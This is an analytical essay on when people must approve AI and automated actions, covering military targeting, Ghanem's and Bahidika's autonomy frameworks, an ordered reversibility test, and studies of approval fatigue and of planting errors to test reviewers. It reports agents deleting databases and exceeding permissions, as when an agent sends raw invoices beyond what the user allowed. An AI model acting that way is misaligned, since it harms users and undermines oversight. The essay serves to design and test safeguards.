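A person probably approved the strike. The retired general David Petraeus believes so, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. US doctrine includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone requested one.

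Military staff and the software's supplier, Palantir, also seem to have had different ideas of what Maven was for. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If both accounts are right, each side could have believed checking the data was someone else's job.

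The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms let planners choose their datasets and can flag old data. If the system did receive outdated data, the institute would call that a preventable failure to configure it properly. On that view, the decisive human choice may have been how someone configured the system long before anyone looked at this target.

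How much AI contributed is uncertain. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators now have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. That is a serious problem, but the Minab entry had been wrong for about ten years, and a few more minutes would have helped only if the reviewer used them to look at recent images. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, connects AI to such mistakes more convincingly. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI which copies existing military tasks can make this kind of error faster.

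The official findings could change this account. A preliminary Pentagon investigation reportedly found in March that the United States was at fault. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says that an independent investigation began the same month and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

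### Whether more checkpoints would help

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack and no chance to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to sort out problems. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so several small failures can combine faster than anyone can understand them.

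Perrow called the results "normal" accidents because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare. He thought adding safety devices could make matters worse, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He also believed that managing a complex system requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, while managing a tightly coupled one requires central control and immediate obedience, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both.

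Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to manage it. On US aircraft carriers, crews land jets on a crowded, moving deck with few serious accidents. The researchers found constant training and overlapping checks. Authority also moved with the situation, which directly answers Perrow's dilemma. In routine work, orders came from the top, but when something went wrong, the person with the most relevant knowledge could take charge, and even junior sailors could stop a landing.

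These studies don't refute all of Perrow's theory. The researchers chose organisations with good records, so their work can't show how many others did the same things and still had disasters. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the control of US nuclear weapons, which also had an excellent record, and found a series of close calls. Perrow's theory has a weakness too, because it gives no accident rate and so a long safe period cannot count against it.

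For AI agents, the more useful part of Perrow's argument is that coupling is partly a choice. A carrier crew cannot stop the sea from moving, but a software company can add a delay like Railway's, which gives people time to find an error that no checkpoint was designed to catch. The crews' methods would be harder to copy because they depend on practising similar tasks with familiar equipment, and AI agents may change every few months.

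### Which earlier decisions need the same care

A decision made long before the final act should itself count as an irreversible-failure point if a mistake in it could cause a severe and irreversible failure and nobody could later notice and correct the mistake in time. The decision needs less attention if the final reviewer would see the mistake.

| Earlier decision | When it counts | What someone must understand | Example |
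|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Later tests take its assumptions for granted | What the design assumes about people and conditions | Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly counter MCAS |
| Data | Reviewers see conclusions but not the evidence | Where the data came from, how old it is and what has changed | The database entry for Minab |
| Limit or inspection interval | A machine or person acts on it without asking again | When it stops being safe, and what repeated use adds up to | The rule against filling the pressuriser at Three Mile Island |
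| Permission | It allows more than the task needs | The worst thing anyone could do with it | The PocketOS access token |

Permissions are the easiest of these to overlook, because granting one has no immediate effect. Bahidika considers a personal assistant program that is given access to its user's bank account and later sends money to the wrong person. Bahidika puts most of the blame on the developer, for accepting such access without requiring approval of each payment, and some on the user, for granting it. Both made these mistakes before anyone asked for a transfer.

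An earlier decision is usually easy to correct until someone acts on it. An analyst could have corrected the Minab entry in very little time on any day before the strike. But nothing prompted anyone to do so, since an old entry looks the same as a new one. An expiry date would provide that prompt. A target entry could become unusable after two years unless an analyst confirms it, and an access token could stop working when its task ends.

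Letting an agent's permissions expire is safe only where it is safe for the agent to do nothing. An agent that guards a network against intruders should therefore fall back to narrower permissions instead of losing them all.

Regular confirmation takes less work than it may seem. O'Connor reports 13,000 targets struck in the first month of the war. If confirming a site took half an hour, checking a list that long every two years would take about 3,250 hours a year, or the work of two full-time analysts. They would have to attach a recent image to each entry, because a signature alone would show only that someone had renewed the entry.

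## A combined test, applied to cases

To decide where people must stay involved, a government or company can list categories of decision, such as launching nuclear weapons, or apply criteria, such as severity and reversibility, to each action. A list is easier to enforce because nobody has to argue about whether a listed decision is serious, but it covers only the decisions its writers thought of.

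### What lists of categories miss

The EU AI Act has a category rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. According to Article 14, as published on the European Commission's site, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in those fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the second check may be missing where a mistake would do the most harm. The rule also appears to cover low-stakes uses, so a theatre that used such a system to greet regular visitors by name would need two people to verify each match.

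The rule also does little to define how independent the two people must be. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the system's operator. If the operator announces the match before the second person looks, the second check may add little, as with the double checks of medicines at the children's hospital.

Several states have made a similar rule for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use them. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision itself, which is narrower because it leaves out the information behind the decision. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes modest progress on nuclear risk to concern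 about AI, at a time when traditional arms control is failing. But AI is already entering nuclear systems without the safeguards needed to manage the consequences, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*.

A 1983 incident shows why the information matters. Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Petrov had no power to launch anything, so a rule that reserved only the launch decision for people would have allowed a machine to replace him.

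### What criteria miss

Criteria can cover actions that are on no list, such as deleting a storage volume. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses three: the stakes, reversibility, and what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools. *AGENTREL02-BP05*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those an agent may take alone, those it must report, and those a person must approve. AWS adds that every approval request needs a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

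*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) combines the two approaches. It ranks twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence, from reading a record to creating further agents, and gives each agent a permitted set and a prohibited set. Staff can easily look up an action's class, but the "move funds" class covers both a payment of €10 and one of €10 million.

The main weakness of criteria is that someone has to apply them, often someone who wants to automate the task. Boeing applied accepted criteria to MCAS and still got the wrong hazard rating. It is therefore useful to have a short list of categories in which people must understand the decision, however the case scores.

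### A rule with five criteria

Ghanem's framework for software security, published in July 2026, sets the highest level of autonomy for each action by five criteria:

- consequence, or how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong;
- reversibility, or whether and how quickly someone can undo it;
- time-criticality, which is high when the decision cannot wait for a competent review;
- verifiability, or whether a check exists that is independent of the machine;
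- adversarial exposure, or whether an attacker could shape the information the machine acts on, or the action changes the AI system or its safeguards.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because it "converts an error into a cost". To measure whether a check is independent, Ghanem compares how often it misses the machine's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted from another source. A checker that misses 10% of the planted mistakes but 40% of the machine's own probably shares the machine's blind spots.

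| Highest level allowed | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy (L4) | Undoing is automatic and fast, consequence is low, an independent check is strong and exposure is low | Ranking security alerts |
| Action within pre-authorised limits (L3) | The decision cannot wait for review, and the action is easy to undo or easy to verify; or the action meets all the L4 conditions except one | Blocking a network address for a limited time |
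| Approval of each action (L2) | Consequence is high or undoing is hard, and there is time for an informed review | Merging code that handles passwords |
| Advice only (L1) | Verification is weak, and consequence or exposure is high | Interpreting odd behaviour in a control system that an attacker may have influenced |
| Always a human decision | The decision changes the rules themselves | Changing a specification or limit, accepting remaining risk, replacing a model, disabling a control, closing an incident |

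The table doesn't properly handle an action that is severe, irreversible, hard to verify and too urgent for review. Such an action meets only the conditions for "advice only", but a person would have no time to use the advice. Ghanem's better answer, in the text, is to choose between pre-authorised limits and no automation. The table and the text are also inconsistent about irreversible actions. Under the table's conditions, an urgent one can fall within the limits if it is easy to verify, but in the text Ghanem reserves the limits for reversible actions. Ghanem also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "high" and "low", so two firms could apply the same rule to the same action and get different results.

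### A rule with four tiers

Bahidika's framework uses only stakes and reversibility:

| Tier | Kind of action | Oversight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Auto | Low stakes and reversible | A log and periodic audits | Looking up an order |
| 2. Notify | Medium stakes | An immediate notice, with the right to revoke | Paying a scheduled bill |
| 3. Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse | A person's approval beforehand | Transferring money above a threshold |
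| 4. Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | A ban, or authorisation by several people | Signing a contract with another company |

Applied literally, the fourth tier would forbid an agent from permanently deleting a worthless file. It would also forbid sending e-mail, which Bahidika calls intrinsically irreversible. The examples put routine e-mails in the second tier, where the user may revoke the action, but the recipient may have read the message before the notice arrives.

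Bahidika tried the framework on the April 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, where 177 of the 1,449 incidents had the classifications needed. The pilot combined the severity of harm with the system's autonomy but left out reversibility, so it tested a different rule from the one in the table. It put 121 incidents (68%) in tier 1, nine in tier 2, six in tier 3 and 41 (23%) in tier 4. Agreement between pairs of annotators on the tier was moderate to substantial.

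All 41 incidents in tier 4 had caused tangible harm. Bahidika argues that enforcing the tier would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in the 26 that involved medium or high autonomy. The pilot treats the other 15 inconsistently, counting them in tier 4 at first and in tier 2 later. A more serious problem is that the pilot graded each incident by the harm that followed. Nobody knows that harm in advance, so the result doesn't show that anyone would have put those actions in tier 4 beforehand. The pilot also doesn't estimate how many harmless actions the same rule would have forbidden.

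### Where the two rules disagree

Suppose an AI agent has written a patch for an online shop and is ready to install it on the live site. Ghanem lets the agent install it without approval if the patch passes a fixed set of automatic tests, goes to a small group of users first and can be rolled back automatically. Bahidika lists installing software on a live system under "approve" or "forbid" and makes no exception for patches that can be rolled back.

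The better answer depends on what the patch changes. If it changes the colour of a button, a rollback restores everything, and asking for approval wastes someone's time. But suppose the patch goes first to 1% of 200,000 customers and shows them each other's addresses. A rollback restores the program, but it can't undo the disclosure of those 2,000 people's addresses. Ghanem's exception is safe only if "reversible" covers the patch's effects as well as its code. Bahidika's rule would prevent the leak only if the person approving the patch noticed the flaw.

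The two rules also disagree about urgent actions. If an agent finds an intruder copying records from a live server, Ghanem lets the agent disconnect the server at once, provided the firm has tested automatic restoration. Bahidika counts changes to live systems as high-stakes, so a person would have to approve the disconnection. The four tiers include no criterion for how long the decision can wait.

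### An ordered test

The following test combines aviation's severity grades, research on reversible actions, nuclear safety's comparison of time available with time required, and radiotherapy's independent checks. Nobody has tried it as a whole.

1. Find the worst credible outcome if the machine acts wrongly, or fails to act, and nobody intervenes. Count repeated actions together. If the people affected could reasonably accept that outcome, the machine may act within ordinary limits and the test ends.
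2. Ask whether those responsible could restore the earlier state, or compensate acceptably, by a method they have tested. If so, set limits in advance that keep every mistake within reach of that method. If not, look for a redesign that would make the action reversible, such as a delay or a saved copy, and start again.
3. If the action is still irreversible, compare the intervention window with the measured time that people need to notice, diagnose and act. When an action waits for approval, the window ends when further waiting would itself do irreversible harm.
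4. Look for a check that doesn't share the machine's data or assumptions and would reveal a wrong action before it takes effect. If there is such a check and enough time, a person approves each act. If there is a check but too little time, the machine may act within limits set in advance, provided that a false alarm would do less harm than a delay. Without a check, the decision should not be automated.
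5. Decide which ability people must keep, and name the people who must keep it.

| Outcome | Ability needed | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | To explain what the limits assume, and to stop the machine | The person who sets the limits and the person on duty |
| Approval of each act | To reach or check the decision independently | The person who approves |
| Redesign to make the act reversible | To undo the action | The staff on call |
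| No automation | To do the task without the machine | The people who do the task |

Redesign comes before approval because it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert. If an action is too fast for people and has no reliable check, having a person decide instead will do no better. The organisation then has to slow the process down or not run it, as Bainbridge concluded about plants that could fail within seconds.

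The answers depend on what someone considers "credible" and "acceptable", so the team that wants to automate should not have the final say. Ghanem gives such decisions to an accountable owner who is independent of the team that builds or runs the models.

### When nobody knows whether an action is reversible

An organisation should treat an action as irreversible until someone has shown otherwise. Waghmare and Sufi's software follows this rule by putting any tool it doesn't recognise in the irreversible class. A saved copy can lower the class only if the system confirms, before the action, that the copy exists. If saving fails, the original class applies again.

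Wrongly treating a deletion as reversible is much the worse mistake, because the firm may lose the data. If the firm wrongly treats it as irreversible, people approve some requests unnecessarily until an engineer tests the recovery on a copy, which might take an afternoon. The test result needs an expiry date. Some recoveries can't be tested at all, such as one that depends on the recipient of a confidential file deleting it without reading it.

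This default is unsafe where doing nothing is dangerous. A system that controls a patient's breathing can't stop when it gets an unfamiliar reading. It needs a fallback that people chose in advance, such as a fixed breathing rate with an alarm.

### Deleting a production database

A company that loses its live database may lose the records it runs on, and it cannot restore them if it loses the backups too. A deletion that takes seconds, like the one at PocketOS, leaves no time to intervene.

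Under the test, the right response is redesign, such as Railway's 48-hour delay. Abdelwahab describes the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Narrower access would also make the worst outcome less severe. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab admits that the company didn't make clear which kind of token to choose.

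Someone still has to notice the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes an accounting archive at 18:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before the accountants return. A five-day delay would cover the weekend and require only some extra storage. An engineer on call must be able to cancel the deletion and restore the archive, but doesn't need to know why the agent deleted it.

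### Automated insulin dosing

An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor about every five minutes and adjusts a pump. Insulin cannot be removed from the body once the pump delivers it, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death. A user who is awake can usually compensate by eating sugar, but the same overdose may be irreversible if the user is asleep.

Approving every adjustment would mean 288 decisions a day, including some during sleep, so the test leads to limits set in advance. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dl. If a faulty reading makes the pump deliver one unit too many, a user at 130 falls to about 80, which is safe. Two units too many would bring the user to about 30, which is life-threatening. The limit on extra insulin for this user should therefore be nearer to one unit than two. A fingertip blood test can check the reading without relying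 on the sensor.

The doctor and the user set the limits, so they need to be able to explain the assumptions behind them, such as that the user's sensitivity to insulin hasn't changed. The user, or a parent if the user is a child, must also be able to treat low glucose and inject insulin by hand. Leaving the pump off is safe only for a short time, because pumps normally use fast-acting insulin and the body soon runs out.

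### A reactor trip

A reactor trip is an automatic shutdown. If a reactor fails to trip when it should, the core may be damaged beyond repair within seconds or minutes, too quickly for a person to approve the trip first. After an unnecessary trip, the plant loses some electricity output but remains safe as long as cooling continues. The test therefore allows the machine to act within limits set in advance, as does Ghanem's rule. Bahidika's rule, applied literally to such a high-stakes action, would require approval, and waiting for it could destroy the reactor.

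Many nuclear plants measure each important condition with four separate channels and trip the reactor if any two detect danger. If each channel fails independently one time in 1,000, the chance that at least three fail together, which would prevent the trip, is about four in a billion. But if a shared calibration error disables all four one time in 100,000, that error is 2,500 times as likely to prevent the trip. So the engineers who set and calibrate the channels need the deepest understanding, long before the emergency. Operators must be able to trip the reactor by hand and keep it cool afterwards.

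### Approving a radiotherapy plan

A wrong radiotherapy plan can kill or permanently injure a patient, and nobody can remove radiation that the body has absorbed. But staff usually have days between the plan and the first treatment, and a second program can recalculate the dose. Here the test requires a person to approve each plan.

The physicist must be able to reproduce the dose by an independent method. This check won't reveal a tumour outlined in the wrong place, because both calculations use the same outline. The doctor must therefore also be able to explain why the plan treats some areas and spares others, using the scans and not only the program's summary.

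The number of radiotherapy sessions changes how long staff have to correct a mistake. Suppose a plan prescribes 60 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) in 30 equal sessions, and an error adds 10% to each. If staff find it after three sessions, the patient has received 0.6 gray too much, which they may be able to subtract from the remaining 27 sessions. If the whole treatment is a single large dose, staff can correct the error only before the beam starts.

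### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't recall the copies. If the model can only translate recipes, the worst outcome is minor and the test ends there. If it might help someone attack a power grid, publication could lead to a severe and irreversible failure.

The developer has plenty of time and can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can withdraw access if something goes wrong. It cannot do this once it has published the weights. Outside testers can look for dangerous abilities before publication, but other people can later retrain the weights, remove their safeguards and connect them to tools that did not exist during testing. A test that finds no dangerous abilities is therefore weak evidence that the later versions have none.

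Strictly applied, the test rules out leaving this decision to a machine, but under it no person could check a model well enough to approve publication either. Every sufficiently capable model would therefore stay unpublished. That would do harm, since published weights let researchers examine a model and let a hospital run it without sending patients' records to another company. They also keep a few developers from controlling the technology, and a loss of competition may be hard to reverse too.

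The answer is less strict if someone else has already published equally capable weights, because another release then adds little harm. Otherwise, anyone who publishes accepts a risk on behalf of people who had no say. That is a reason to give the decision to an institution that answers to those people, though even it would lack a reliable check.

### How much work approval would take

Anthropic examined 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through its public interface and, in February 2026, judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, irreversible. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the median approval took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of earlier steps. At those speeds, one person could review the 8,000 irreversible actions in 36 to 86 hours. Reviewing all 998,481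 would take about 4,500 hours even with the ordinary prompt.

These totals are probably too low. A few long decisions can take more time than many short ones, and a median doesn't reflect that. An engineer might also need ten minutes to check a deletion properly, in which case the 8,000 reviews would take about 1,330 hours.

The 0.8% is also uncertain. Claude assigned the labels, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy limits. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, more than half of the 8,000 irreversible labels would be wrong. Claude judged each action in isolation, so it could have missed harmless steps that add up to an irreversible result. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, and some were tests with no real effect. The sample covers one company's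 models up to early 2026.

The share of tools that are irreversible is much larger than the share of actions that are. Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels put 21.5% of 536 tools in the irreversible class, but agents may use those tools rarely. The number of approval prompts also depends on the threshold for requiring approval. Waghmare and Sufi's software would have required approval 1,904 times in records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, or for 22% of the actions, because it also requires approval for actions that are compensable or hard to recover from.

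Suppose a firm's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 0.8% are irreversible. At 33 seconds per approval, one person would need more than seven hours a day to approve all 800 irreversible actions. If delays and saved copies made three quarters of those actions reversible, approving the remaining 200 would take less than two hours.

### What happens when people are asked too often

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests. Most requests are safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they look harder when judging the work as a whole, but they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

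An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the number blocked only to 943. Anthropic published these results to support making the checker the default. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

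*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed software practitioners and found that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

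Better prompts help somewhat. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers requests from an imaginary agent, half of them unsafe. In one unsafe request, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had copied the raw invoices into the attachment. An ordinary prompt showed an approved recipient and a harmless file name. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests with ordinary prompts, 32.5% with a full log and 24.2% when the screen also stated the combined effect of the steps. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, so the experiment is stronger evidence for giving people the relevant history than for any particular way of arranging it.

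In the same study, people who saw the combined effect refused 14% of the legitimate requests. At that rate, a reviewer who handled 800 legitimate requests a day would wrongly stop more than 100 of them. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, and saw far more unsafe ones than a reviewer would at work, so real reviewers may well catch a smaller share of the unsafe requests.

Writing limits in advance avoids constant prompts but takes skill. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who wrote their own rules for an agent with people who approved each action. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than approving each action did. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result is still a reason to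 test any set of limits on known good and bad actions before relying on it.

### Testing the reviewer

Gan and Gan suggest planting errors to measure skill, and these errors can also show whether reviewers still notice mistakes. The experiment with 1,053 testers shows how to plant them safely. It changed only the text of the request, and approving the request ran nothing dangerous. Ghanem recommends repeating such tests regularly and asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

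A reviewer must catch 29 planted errors in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they catch at least 90% of such errors. If the reviewer handles 20 requests each working day and one in 50 is planted, this takes more than three months. A firm that needs an answer sooner can run a drill with many cases in one day, but people pay more attention when they know they are in a drill.

Planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes the machine makes. If they all name the same imaginary customer, reviewers will learn to spot the name. Ghanem advises keeping the test cases secret and changing them often. A new version of the model may need new cases.

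Ordinary records can show that a reviewer is failing, even without planted errors. Suppose a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, and a reviewer has approved 500 in a row. Those cases should include about ten mistakes. A reviewer who catches half of all mistakes would have less than a 1% chance of approving all 500, so this one is almost certainly catching fewer than half.

Drills should cover stopping the machine as well as judging its requests, and Ghanem suggests timing both. If reviewers do badly, the firm should first send them fewer requests with better information. If they still miss most planted errors, their approval offers little protection, and the firm has to make the action reversible or stop automating it.
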